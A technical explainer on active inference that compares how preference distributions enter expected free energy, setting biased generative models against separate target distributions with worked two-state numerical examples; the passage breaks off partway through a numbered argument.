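# Preference distributions and biased generative models in expected free energy

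## What is expected free energy, and where do preferences enter it?

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and decide. It came out of theoretical neuroscience, chiefly from the work of Karl Friston at University College London. Its central proposal is that an agent uses one probabilistic model of its surroundings both to work out what is going on and to choose what to do. *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) lists applications including addiction, trust games, maze foraging, reading and the eye movements people make when searching a scene.

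Expected free energy is the score an active inference agent gives each possible course of action, and the agent favours those with the lowest score. The score depends on what the agent predicts will happen, how much it expects to learn, and a probability distribution that encodes which outcomes it wants. Active inference has no separate reward function, whereas economics and reinforcement learning usually give an agent a utility or reward function and have it maximise the expected total.

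A probability of 0.8 for rain ordinarily expresses the belief that rain is likely, but in a preference distribution it means that the agent wants rain. Researchers disagree about whether a preference distribution is part of the agent's model of the world or a separate object.

### The model and the free energy of the present

Hidden states, written *s*, are conditions of the world that the agent cannot observe directly, such as the location of a mouse in long grass. Observations, written *o* and called outcomes in many papers, are what reaches the agent's senses. The agent's generative model is a joint probability distribution P(o, s), which assigns a probability to every combination of observation and hidden state.

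The word "generative" fits because one can run the model forwards to produce imaginary data. In the procedure Parr and Friston describe, one first draws a starting state from a list of initial probabilities. The next step uses the likelihood mapping, a matrix A whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability of observation *i* when the hidden state is *j*. One draws an observation from the probabilities in the current state's column, picks an action, and draws the next state using the transition matrix for that action. The process then repeats from the observation step.

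In most of this literature, a policy, written π, is a sequence of future actions. Elsewhere in control theory, the word usually means a rule that picks an action for each state.

Perception runs the model backwards. The agent starts with a prior P(s) over hidden states, receives an observation, and wants the posterior P(s|o), the probability of each state given what it has just seen. Bayes' rule supplies it:

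$$P(s|o) = \frac{P(o|s)\,P(s)}{P(o)}$$

The denominator P(o) is the probability that the model assigns to the observation, summed over every hidden state that could have produced it. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood or the model evidence. Its negative logarithm, −ln P(o), is the surprise of the observation. Much of the later confusion concerns P(o).

In a large model the sum behind P(o) is too long to compute, so the agent works with an approximate posterior Q(s) and tries to bring it close to the true one. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

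$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q \,\|\, P\big) = \sum_s Q(s)\,\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. The average is taken over Q, the distribution on the left, so swapping the two generally changes its value. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Variational free energy, F, follows in two lines:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)\big]$$

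$$\phantom{F} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s)\,\|\,P(s|o)\big) - \ln P(o) \;\geq\; -\ln P(o)$$

𝔼 denotes an average over the distribution in its subscript. The second line follows from the product rule, P(o, s) = P(s|o)P(o). Because a KL divergence cannot be negative, F is never smaller than the surprise. And because ln P(o) does not depend on Q, an agent that adjusts Q can lower F only by moving Q towards the true posterior.

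Suppose, for example, that two states are equally likely and that a signal has probability 0.6 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. When the signal arrives, its surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats, and the true posterior is (0.6, 0.4). An agent that ignores the signal and keeps its belief at (0.5, 0.5) has a free energy of 0.714. Revising the belief to (0.6, 0.4) lowers free energy to its minimum of 0.693, and none of these calculations involve the agent's preferences.

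### The free energy of the future

Planning is harder because the observation has not arrived yet. All the agent can do is predict, for each policy, which states will follow and which observations those states will produce. This prediction is the forecast distribution. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, build it from the agent's current posterior, the transition probabilities and the likelihood mapping. For one step ahead, write Q(s|π) for the predicted states under policy π. The predicted observations are then

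$$Q(o|\pi) = \sum_s P(o|s)\,Q(s|\pi)$$

Write C(o) for the preference distribution over observations. The expected free energy of the policy, G(π), is

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[H(P(o|s))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here H is entropy, the average of −ln *p* over a distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is. Risk is the gap between the observations the agent predicts and those it wants. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the observation even if the agent knew the hidden state. It is high when one state can produce many different observations, as with a faulty thermometer whose readings vary while the temperature stays constant. It is low when each state reliably produces a single observation. For a policy of several steps, researchers usually compute G at each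 step and add the results.

Many papers start from a different expression:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s|\pi)\big)\Big]}_{\text{information gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}\big[\ln C(o)\big]}_{\text{expected log preference}}$$

Information gain, or epistemic value, is the amount by which the agent expects the next observation to change its beliefs about hidden states. The expected log preference is also called pragmatic value or extrinsic value. Both terms have a minus sign in G, so an agent that minimises G seeks informative observations as well as preferred ones. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a hungry owl. Flying straight at its prey works only if the owl already knows where the mouse is. Otherwise it does better to fly first to a vantage point overhead,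 where there is no food but it can look for the mouse.

The two expressions for G are equal, and the proof is short. Write out the logarithms in risk and ambiguity, taking every average over the forecast:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(o|\pi) - \ln C(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(o|s)\big]$$

Collect the two terms that do not involve C:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(o|s)}{Q(o|\pi)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln C(o)\big]$$

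Bayes' rule, with every factor taken from the forecast, gives

$$\frac{P(o|s)}{Q(o|\pi)} = \frac{Q(s|o,\pi)}{Q(s|\pi)}$$

Substituting the right-hand side into the logarithm turns the average into the information gain. Champion and colleagues prove the same equality in the opposite direction, from information gain to risk plus ambiguity. The step using Bayes' rule requires that the policy affects observations only through the hidden states, which holds in the models under discussion. It also requires the exact posterior of the forecast. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) puts an approximation sign at the corresponding step because an agent that does approximate inference has only an approximate posterior.

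The proof leaves C(o) unchanged, so these two forms are equal whatever the agent prefers. Other forms of expected free energy, including some with preferences over hidden states, are not always equal to these two. Researchers also dispute whether an agent that minimises variational free energy must minimise expected free energy.

### Two states, two signals

The following example is small enough to check on a pocket calculator. Champion and colleagues supply the likelihood mapping and the preferences, though the policies "stay" and "move" are not part of their example. The world has two hidden states, and the agent receives one of two signals:

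| Probability of | in state 1 | in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| signal 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| signal 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agent's preferences over signals are C = (0.8, 0.2), so it prefers signal 1. It predicts state probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) if it stays and (0.9, 0.1) if it moves. The predicted probability of signal 1 is therefore 0.5 if it stays and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 if it moves.

For "move", the risk is 0.58 ln(0.58/0.8) + 0.42 ln(0.42/0.2) = 0.125 nats. The ambiguity is 0.673 nats, the entropy of a 0.6/0.4 split, because both columns of the table have that split. The total is 0.798 nats.

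The other form takes more steps. If the agent moves and then receives signal 1, its belief in state 1 rises from 0.9 to 0.931. If it receives signal 2, that belief falls to 0.857. The KL divergences for these changes are 0.0059 and 0.0091 nats. Their average, weighted by 0.58 and 0.42, is an information gain of 0.007. The expected log preference is 0.58 ln 0.8 + 0.42 ln 0.2 = −0.805. Expected free energy is therefore −0.007 + 0.805 = 0.798, as before.

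| In nats, except the signals | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted signals | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.58, 0.42) |
| Risk | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Ambiguity | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| **Risk plus ambiguity** | **0.896** | **0.798** |
| Information gain | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Expected log preference | −0.916 | −0.805 |
| **Minus information gain, minus expected log preference** | **0.896** | **0.798** |

"Move" is better overall by 0.098 nats. It is better by 0.111 nats on expected log preference, while "stay" is more informative by only 0.013 nats, because an agent that is already 90 per cent sure of the state has little left to learn.

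This trade-off may not be obvious from the risk and ambiguity rows alone, because ambiguity is identical for the two policies. Information still affects the choice, but in this form its effect is part of the risk term, which depends on how spread out the predicted signals are as well as on how well they match the preferences.

The agent does not simply take the policy with the lowest score. It turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates each score and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, write the rule as

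$$P(\pi) = \sigma\big(-\zeta\, G(\pi)\big)$$

where σ is the softmax and ζ is a precision parameter that sets how sharply the agent discriminates between policies. With ζ = 1 and no prior bias towards either policy, the agent moves with probability 0.524 and stays with probability 0.476. With ζ = 10 the probability of moving rises to 0.727. The minus sign matters, since without it the agent would favour the worst policy. Millidge and colleagues leave it out of their printed softmax, although the line just above it in their derivation requires it.

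### Inside the logarithm

Written out for one step, the part of expected free energy that involves preferences is

$$-\sum_o Q(o|\pi)\,\ln C(o)$$

The weights in this sum come from the forecast. The preference distribution appears only inside the logarithm, where it sets a penalty of 0.223 nats for signal 1 and 1.609 nats for signal 2. For "move", these penalties are weighted by the signals' predicted probabilities, 0.58 and 0.42, rather than by the preference distribution's 0.8 and 0.2.

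If we reverse the preferences to (0.2, 0.8), so that the agent wants signal 2, its forecasts remain (0.5, 0.5) and (0.58, 0.42), and the information gains do not change either. The score of "stay" remains 0.896, but the score of "move" rises to 1.020. With ζ = 1, the agent now stays with probability 0.531, so the reversal has changed its more likely choice without changing its predictions.

If the agent instead averaged over its preferences, the sum would be −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), about 0.500 nats, for every policy, including "stay" and "move". An agent that assumed outcomes would match its preferences therefore could not use this term to compare policies.

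Because the score uses the logarithm of C, an outcome with a probability of exactly zero under C carries an infinite penalty, and any policy with even the slightest chance of producing it has an infinite score. Modellers who want to discourage an outcome without ruling it out must give it a small positive probability.

The agent believes that signal 1 has a 50 per cent chance of arriving if it stays and a 58 per cent chance if it moves. The arithmetic doesn't require it to believe that the chance is 80 per cent. A table of penalties with the same entries would produce the same scores. Any case for calling C a belief must therefore rest on something other than this arithmetic, as the historical case did.

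### One symbol for two things

The idea goes back to 2012 work by Friston and colleagues on optimal control without cost functions, which *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) summarises. The paper argues that standard control theory's explanation of behaviour as the maximisation of value is circular, because value is just whatever function optimal behaviour maximises. Friston and colleagues replaced the reward function with prior beliefs about the states that the agent should come to occupy. The agent expects to follow a low-cost path through the world, and it acts so that its observations confirm this expectation. They illustrated the scheme with the mountain car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. On this account, value *is* log evidence, the logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives to what it observes.

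The forward-looking score developed over the next three years. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) gave the agent a prior belief that its actions minimise the KL divergence between the states it desires and the states it can attain. This divergence is close to the risk term above, with states in place of signals. In 2015 Friston and colleagues divided expected free energy into extrinsic and epistemic value. An agent with this score explores while there is something to learn, then exploits what it knows.

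The notation carried over from the 2012 argument. In their 2016 paper, Friston and colleagues define the utility of an outcome as ln P(o) and describe preferences as "simply outcomes that an agent or phenotype expects to encounter". P also denotes the generative model, and P(o) is also the denominator in Bayes' rule.

Parr and Friston use P(o) for both the model evidence and the preference. Early in their paper, −ln P(o) is the surprise that variational free energy bounds, so P(o) is the evidence. In their formula for expected free energy, ln P(o) is the extrinsic value, so P(o) is the preference, and in their list of symbols, C is a "prior" with the same expression. They then say that the preference is "the same as the evidence" for a model. But according to their abstract, prior beliefs about outcomes in the standard scheme are outside the generative model and affect only the agent's prior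 over policies. It is hard to see how both statements can be true of the same P(o).

Mazzaglia and colleagues still use p(o) both for the evidence, when dealing with the past, and for preferred outcomes, when dealing with the future. *Natural language syntax complies with the free-energy principle* (2024) also gives one term two labels, "expected log evidence" on one line and "extrinsic value" on the next.

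The two meanings give different values in the two-signal world. If the agent moves and signal 2 arrives, the surprise under its forecast is −ln 0.42, or 0.868 nats, while the "surprise" under its preferences is −ln 0.2, or 1.609 nats. For signal 1, the values are 0.545 and 0.223 nats. "The agent minimises surprise" is therefore a different claim under each distribution, and a reader who sees only P(o) cannot tell which one the writer means.

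Champion and colleagues call the bare P(o) "overloaded" and argue that preferences cannot belong to the generative model at all. They point out that a joint distribution has only one marginal over observations, which in the generative model is the marginal likelihood. They therefore move preferences into a separate target distribution with its own letter. Millidge and colleagues mark the preference with a tilde, which removes the ambiguity in notation, but they treat it as part of a *biased* generative model, a version of the agent's model in which the agent's preferred outcomes are probable.

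Both proposals give 0.896 for "stay" and 0.798 for "move", so the scores don't distinguish them. They differ in whether the preference can also affect what the agent infers and predicts. It can if it is a marginal of the agent's own model, because Bayes' rule then ties it to the hidden states and to the matrix A. If the preference is a separate target, it affects inference and prediction only if someone adds a link to them.

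## How does a biased generative model differ from a target distribution?

Where an agent stores a preference determines whether that preference can change what the agent believes about the present. The literature contains three main arrangements. In continuous-time active inference, the agent has a single model, and its goals are prior beliefs within that model. Millidge and colleagues give the agent an unbiased model and a temporary biased copy for planning. Champion and colleagues put preferences in a target distribution, outside any generative model.

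### One model with the goal inside it

Active inference was first formulated in continuous time, as Millidge and colleagues note. In this version, the agent continuously adjusts its action in whichever direction lowers variational free energy, rather than scoring a list of policies. Its goal is a setpoint, the value a control system tries to maintain, given by the mean of a prior belief.

Take an animal that needs to keep its body at 37 degrees Celsius. Its model has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior over body temperature, centred on 37, and its sensor reads 35. Write *y* for the reading, μ for the animal's estimate of its temperature, and Π for precision, which is the inverse of variance. A high sensory precision means that the animal treats its sensor as nearly free of noise. A high prior precision means that it holds firmly to 37. Apart from constants, the free energy is

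$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Pi_y\,(y-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Pi_0\,(\mu-37)^2$$

The first term penalises an estimate that disagrees with the sensor, and the second penalises one that disagrees with the prior. If both precisions equal 1, an estimate of 35 costs 2 nats, and so does an estimate of 37. The best estimate is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

$$\mu = \frac{\Pi_y\,y + \Pi_0 \cdot 37}{\Pi_y + \Pi_0} = \frac{35 + 37}{2} = 36$$

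At 36 degrees the free energy is 1 nat, the lowest value perception alone can reach. The animal now believes its temperature is 36 degrees, one degree above the reading.

Action can lower the free energy further because it can change the reading. If the animal shivers and the reading rises to 36, the best estimate becomes 36.5 and the free energy falls to 0.25. When the reading reaches 37, it matches both the estimate and the prior, and the free energy is zero. To find the right direction, the animal needs to know how its actions affect its sensor, knowledge that Millidge and colleagues call a forward model, but it doesn't need to compare alternative futures.

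An animal with a flat prior would estimate 35, the same as the reading, so it would have no error to remove by shivering. The animal in the example shivers because its prior differs from its sensor reading and perception cannot fully remove the difference.

This simple version leaves out rates of change. The full scheme tracks them, so the agent in effect infers a short stretch of trajectory instead of a single instant. Millidge and colleagues cite several applications, including a 2018 paper by Baltieri and Buckley that interprets PID controllers, a common type of feedback controller, in terms of active inference.

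### Why the agent has to discount its senses

The same disagreement creates a problem for movement. To lift a resting arm, a person has to predict that the arm is moving while sensory evidence shows that it is still. If the person gives this evidence too much weight, it overrides the prediction and the arm stays still. The proposed solution is sensory attenuation, a temporary reduction in the precision that the person assigns to sensory evidence.

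The temperature example shows the effect. The prior precision is 1 throughout, and the reading is 35:

| Sensory precision | Estimate | Gap between estimate and reading | Gap × sensory precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 35.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 36.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1/9 | 36.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Suppose a reflex responds to the gap between the estimate and the reading, and needs a gap of at least half a degree to overcome the body's heat loss. At a sensory precision of 9, the animal correctly perceives that it is cold, but the gap is too small for the reflex to overcome the heat loss. At a precision of 1/9, the gap is 1.8 degrees, which is large enough.

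The argument requires the strength of the reflex to be separate from the weight that the senses receive in perception. In the bare equation for *F*, sensory precision sets both, and the push towards action is the gap multiplied by that precision. Attenuation then weakens the push, as the last column of the table shows. So the claim that an agent must lower its sensory precision to act depends on how the modeller connects perception to movement, and doesn't follow from free-energy minimisation alone.

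Observations can also change a setpoint in the model. Suppose the animal treats 37 as an estimate of its usual temperature, with a precision of 1. A single reading of 35 then lowers the setpoint to 36.33 degrees, and a long illness would lower it much further. This is sensible for a belief about body temperature but dangerous for a goal, so a modeller who wants a stable goal has to fix the mean or make it very resistant to evidence.

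### An unbiased model and a biased copy

Millidge and colleagues object to relying on a biased model alone. An agent has to infer its current state and predict the results of its actions accurately, and a bias towards preferred outcomes would seem to impair both. They therefore give the agent two models. The first is veridical, meaning only that the agent's desires don't bias it, so it can still be wrong or incomplete. The agent learns this model from experience and uses it to perceive the present. To plan, it creates the second model, a temporary copy of the first that is biased towards the outcomes it wants.

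The agent then chooses the policy whose forecast is closest to the biased copy:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o,s|\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o,s)\big)$$

The tilde marks the biased distribution. Millidge and colleagues call this divergence the Free Energy of the Expected Future and propose it as a replacement for expected free energy.

In the temperature example, the veridical model might have a nearly flat prior, so the animal's estimate is 35. Suppose this model predicts a reading of 35 if the animal rests and 37 if it shivers, and the biased copy expects 37. If all three distributions are Gaussian with a variance of 1, the divergence between two of them is half the squared difference of their means. The divergence from the biased copy is then 2 nats for resting and zero for shivering. The animal shivers without ever believing that it is warmer than 35 degrees, and it doesn't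 need to discount its senses because the movement doesn't have to come from an error between belief and sensation.

This approach requires a more demanding model, because the animal has to predict its temperature after it shivers, whereas the reflex needed only the direction in which shivering changes the reading. Millidge and colleagues limit their argument to discrete time and warn that their conclusions may differ in continuous time.

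This formulation does not apply the bias to the present. Once an observation has arrived, the biased and veridical likelihoods are taken to be equal, on the grounds that it is no use wanting the present to be different. The 37-degree prior, by contrast, biases the estimate of the present at every moment.

This arrangement may not really involve two generative models. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that one could also describe it as a single unbiased model and a plain distribution over desired states and observations. They add that ordinary expected free energy also seems to need two models, since it uses one objective for inference and another for planning. They consider it an open philosophical question when a mathematical object counts as a "generative model".

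### A forecast and a target

Champion and colleagues drop the second generative model. Their generative model covers the time up to the present, and they use two other distributions for the future: the forecast, which represents the agent's predictions, and the target, which represents what it wants.

The forecast is meant to fix an error in earlier derivations. Bayes' rule relates the factors of a single joint distribution, but earlier authors often applied it to factors from two different distributions, the generative model and the approximate posterior. The approximate posterior doesn't assign probabilities to observations, because they have already happened. The forecast combines the necessary factors from both into one joint distribution, so Bayes' rule applies.

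For one step ahead, the target is

$$T(o,s) = P(o|s)\,C(s)$$

Here C(s) is a preference distribution over hidden states, and P(o|s) is the ordinary likelihood mapping. Champion and colleagues allow the target distribution to vary with the policy but expect it usually will not.

The target therefore depends partly on the agent's beliefs, because it uses the likelihood mapping from the generative model. In the two-signal world, suppose the agent's preferred distribution over states is (0.8, 0.2). With the original sensor, which is right 60 per cent of the time, the target probability of signal 1 is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If the agent learns that the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, this rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The agent's preferences over states haven't changed, but its preference for signal 1 is stronger, as it should be, because signal 1 is now better evidence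 that the agent is in the state it prefers.

### Hafner and colleagues' shared target

Champion and colleagues credit the idea of a target to *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors include Parr and Friston. That paper uses "target" to mean something rather different from what Champion and colleagues mean by it.

Hafner and colleagues divide the variables of a system into inputs, *x*, and everything else, *z*, which may include the agent's representations, its actions and the parameters of its model. The actual distribution p(x, z) describes how these variables really behave. It includes the environment, which the agent may not know, and the agent's own beliefs and actions, which it can adjust. The target τ(x, z) describes how the agent would like them to behave. Perception and action both reduce the divergence of the first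 from the second, which splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,\tau(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,\tau(z|x)\big)\Big]$$

When the inputs are in the past, the agent can change only its beliefs p(z|x), so it brings them as close as it can to the posterior τ(z|x). This is ordinary variational inference, with τ as the generative model. When the inputs are in the future, the agent can also change p(x) by acting. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) says the "desire distribution" becomes relevant at this point. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) adds that the joint divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between actual and desired inputs, because the last term cannot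 be negative.

The target in this framework is thus both the model under which the agent interprets its inputs and an expression of what the agent prefers. If the target contains a prior centred on 37 degrees and the sensor reads 35, inference under that target gives 36, as in the single biased model. Champion and colleagues, by contrast, keep the target out of the generative model and score policies by expected free energy instead of this joint divergence.

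The actual distribution is the real process, not a forecast of it, so an agent that looks ahead has to estimate it. Hafner and colleagues mention that an agent can do this by planning with a learned world model, trying out the current policy, or replaying stored experience. The agent cannot assume that future inputs will follow the target, because if they already did, as Hafner and colleagues point out, there would be no need to intervene. So even with a shared target, the agent needs another source of predictions when it acts.

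#### Matching the target or seeking its peak

An agent that minimises this divergence tries to match the target, while an active inference agent, according to Hafner and colleagues, seeks the inputs most probable under the target. These aims can lead to different choices when some states are noisier than others. Suppose that an agent wants signals in the proportions (0.8, 0.2) and has nothing left to learn. One available state always produces signal 1, and another produces signal 1 with probability 0.8 and signal 2 with probability 0.2.

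| In nats | Always signal 1 | Signals in proportions 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from preferred signals | 0.223 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.500 |
| Expected free energy | 0.223 | 0.500 |

The agent that minimises the divergence chooses the noisy state, and the agent that minimises expected free energy chooses the reliable one. The first choice is right if 0.8 means that the agent would like signal 1 four times out of five, and the second is right if it means only that the agent prefers signal 1 to signal 2.

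Hafner and colleagues use "expected free energy" for the variational free energy averaged over future inputs, which generally differs from risk plus ambiguity. The two agree in this example because the agent has no information to gain. Hafner and colleagues also show that adding an entropy factor to the target recovers their version of expected free energy. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) similarly derives perception and action from a divergence, without appealing to expected free energy. For perception this divergence is the variational free energy, and for action it differs from an expected free energy by an entropy term.

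#### A target that learns

The agent can also learn the parameters of a shared target from experience. Hafner and colleagues welcome this, arguing that an agent with a flexible model will settle into a niche where it can learn to predict its inputs, and that it may not need task rewards at all. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so whether this would produce useful behaviour is an open question. Learning the target also means that the agent's preferences will change as its model improves, unless part of the target stays fixed.

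One candidate for a fixed part is what they call a reward factor, a term exp(*r*(*x*)) that multiplies the model and makes rewarding inputs more probable. They say it shapes the distribution of inputs without affecting the latent variables, and its effect on the joint distribution shows why.

### Two ways to bias a joint distribution

A modeller who wants a biased joint distribution over observations and states can build it in two ways. The first combines preferred observations with the ordinary posterior, and the second combines the ordinary likelihood with preferred states:

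$$\tilde p(o,s) = C(o)\,P(s|o) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde p(o,s) = P(o|s)\,C(s)$$

Millidge and colleagues use the first form in their main argument and discuss the second in an appendix. Champion and colleagues' target has the second form.

Take the two-signal world with equally likely states and a preference of (0.8, 0.2) over signals. The ordinary posterior gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 after signal 1 and 0.4 after signal 2. The first construction therefore gives the combination of signal 1 and state 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the combination of signal 2 and state 1 a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. State 1 has a total probability of 0.56. Within state 1, the probability of signal 1 is now

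$$\tilde p(\text{signal 1}\,|\,\text{state 1}) = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 0.857$$

The real sensor gives 0.6. In state 2, the probability of signal 1 rises from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.727. In each state, the odds of the preferred signal are four times as high under this joint distribution as they are for the real sensor.

For comparison, give the second construction a preference of (0.8, 0.2) over states:

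| Probability of | Ordinary model | Preferred signals × ordinary posterior | Ordinary likelihood × preferred states |
|---|---|---|---|
| signal 1, in state 1 | 0.6 | **0.857** | 0.6 |
| signal 1, in state 2 | 0.4 | **0.727** | 0.4 |
| state 1, after signal 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.857** |
| state 1, after signal 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.727** |
| signal 1 overall | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| state 1 overall | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.8 |

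The same distorted figures appear in both constructions but in different places. Preferred signals distort the sensor model but not the posterior, and preferred states do the reverse. An agent that used the joint distribution with preferred states for perception would be 73 per cent confident that it was in state 1 after receiving a signal that points to state 2.

The animal with the 37-degree prior perceives with a biased model, which multiplies an ordinary likelihood by a prior over preferred states. This distorts its posterior, so it believes its temperature is 36. Champion and colleagues' target distribution has the same form, but the agent never uses it to interpret observations, so the distortion doesn't affect perception.

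The reward factor belongs to the other construction. It multiplies a joint distribution by a function of the input alone, which changes how probable each input is but not the probabilities of the hidden states given that input. In the two-signal world, a reward factor four times as large for signal 1 as for signal 2 exactly reproduces the middle column of biased figures. An agent could therefore use one target for both perception and action, as Hafner and colleagues propose, and still interpret its past inputs without bias, provided that its preferences are about inputs and enter the target only through this factor.

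#### The first construction changes with the policy

The ordinary posterior depends on how likely each state was before the signal arrived, and that depends on the policy. The figures above assume equal chances, which is what the agent predicts if it stays. If it moves, it expects to be in state 1 with probability 0.9, and the posterior for state 1 is 0.931 after signal 1 and 0.857 after signal 2. Combining these with the same preferred signals gives a different joint distribution:

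| Preferred signals × ordinary posterior | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| signal 1, in state 1 | 0.857 | 0.813 |
| signal 1, in state 2 | 0.727 | 0.659 |
| state 1 overall | 0.56 | 0.916 |

The biased model has changed, although the agent's preferences and sensor have not. Under the second construction, "stay" and "move" share one biased model because neither the likelihood mapping nor the preferred states depend on the policy.

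Papers often leave this dependence out of their notation. Millidge and colleagues, for example, write the posterior without a symbol for the policy. By contrast, *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) reviews a neural-network agent by Fountas and colleagues and writes every factor of the agent's target distribution as conditional on the policy.

The biased model's dependence on the policy can change which policy the agent chooses. Suppose a programmer builds the biased model once, using the posterior for "stay", and scores both policies against it. The expected free energy of "stay" is still 0.896, but that of "move" rises from 0.798 to 1.153, so the agent now prefers to stay. The fixed model gives state 1 a probability of only 0.56, which comes from the forecast for staying and not from the agent's preferences, and the score for "move" now includes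 a penalty for reaching state 1 more often than that.

If the programmer rebuilds the model for each policy, the penalty disappears. The forecast and the biased model then have the same posterior, which cancels out of the divergence between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o,s|\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\,Q(s|o,\pi)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big)$$

Only the preferred signals remain on the right-hand side, so a biased model of this kind adds nothing to the score beyond C(o). The agent can store C(o) and discard the biased copy. This supports the alternative reading that Millidge and colleagues mention, in which the agent has one unbiased model and one distribution of desired outcomes. On that reading, their scheme is much closer to Champion and colleagues' than to a single model that contains a goal.

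#### Whether the two constructions are equivalent

Millidge and colleagues call the two constructions mathematically equivalent. To convert one into the other, they replace the preferred states with an expression containing both the ordinary posterior and the ordinary likelihood. This works only if a single biased distribution can have both that posterior and that likelihood.

Champion and colleagues prove that it generally can't without losing the bias. If the biased distribution has the ordinary likelihood and the ordinary posterior, Bayes' rule gives

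$$\frac{P(o|s)\,P(s)}{P(o)} = \frac{P(o|s)\,C(s)}{C(o)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(s) = P(s)\,\frac{C(o)}{P(o)}$$

The left-hand side of the last equation doesn't depend on the observation, so the ratio C(o)/P(o) must be the same for every observation. Since C(o) and P(o) each sum to one, the ratio must be 1. The preferred states and observations are then just the ones the agent already expected. This fails in the two-signal world, where 0.8 would have to equal 0.5.

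The proof cancels P(o|s), which is valid only where that probability isn't zero. With a perfect sensor, each state produces its own distinct signal, so the observation determines the state and both conditions hold whatever the agent prefers. The proposition is therefore too strong as stated, but it applies to a noisy sensor like the one in the example, where every signal can occur in every state.

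Champion and colleagues trace the problem to Parr and Friston's 2019 derivation, which uses the same symbol for evidence and preference, making an extra assumption hard to see. If the joint distribution in that derivation is the ordinary one, its marginal over observations is the evidence, so the preference must equal the evidence. If the joint distribution is biased, its posterior is also biased, and replacing that posterior with the ordinary one requires a separate assumption. They find no such step in more recent accounts, including the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston.

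An agent defined by preferred signals therefore differs from one defined by preferred states. With preferred states of (0.8, 0.2), staying has a risk of 0.223 nats over states but only 0.007 nats over the signals those states imply. Starting from preferred states also limits the possible preferences over signals to those the sensor could produce from some mixture of states.

### What the agent keeps, learns and predicts with

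In the table below, Hafner and colleagues' framework has a row of its own, because its target is also the agent's model.

| Arrangement | What the agent stores | What evidence can revise | What the agent predicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biased model | A generative model with the setpoint as a prior | Its estimate of the present, and the setpoint too unless the modeller fixes it | The biased model |
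| Millidge and colleagues: veridical model and biased copy | The veridical model and the preferred observations; the copy is temporary | The veridical model, and through it the posterior in the copy, but not the preferred observations | The veridical model |
| Champion and colleagues: forecast and target | The generative model and the preferred states | Beliefs about states, transitions and the sensor, and through the sensor the target's preferred observations, but not the preferred states | The forecast |
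| Hafner and colleagues: shared target | A target that is also the model, with an optional reward factor | Beliefs and any learned parameters of the target, but not a fixed reward factor | A learned world model, trials of the current policy or replayed experience |

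## Does expected free energy follow from variational free energy?

Variational free energy scores an agent's interpretation of observations it already has, while expected free energy scores policies whose observations have not yet occurred. Friston and his collaborators argue that any system that minimises variational free energy must also expect to minimise expected free energy. If they are right, curiosity follows from the same principle as perception, and modellers do not have to add it separately. Millidge and colleagues reply that the argument never establishes what "the free energy of the future" is, and that the most natural candidate would not drive an agent to explore.

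### The argument from contradiction

Parr and Friston present the argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, a proof that assumes the opposite of its conclusion and derives a contradiction. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. A creature minimises free energy both when it perceives and when it acts.
2. It has beliefs about which policy it is following, and its actions make those beliefs true.
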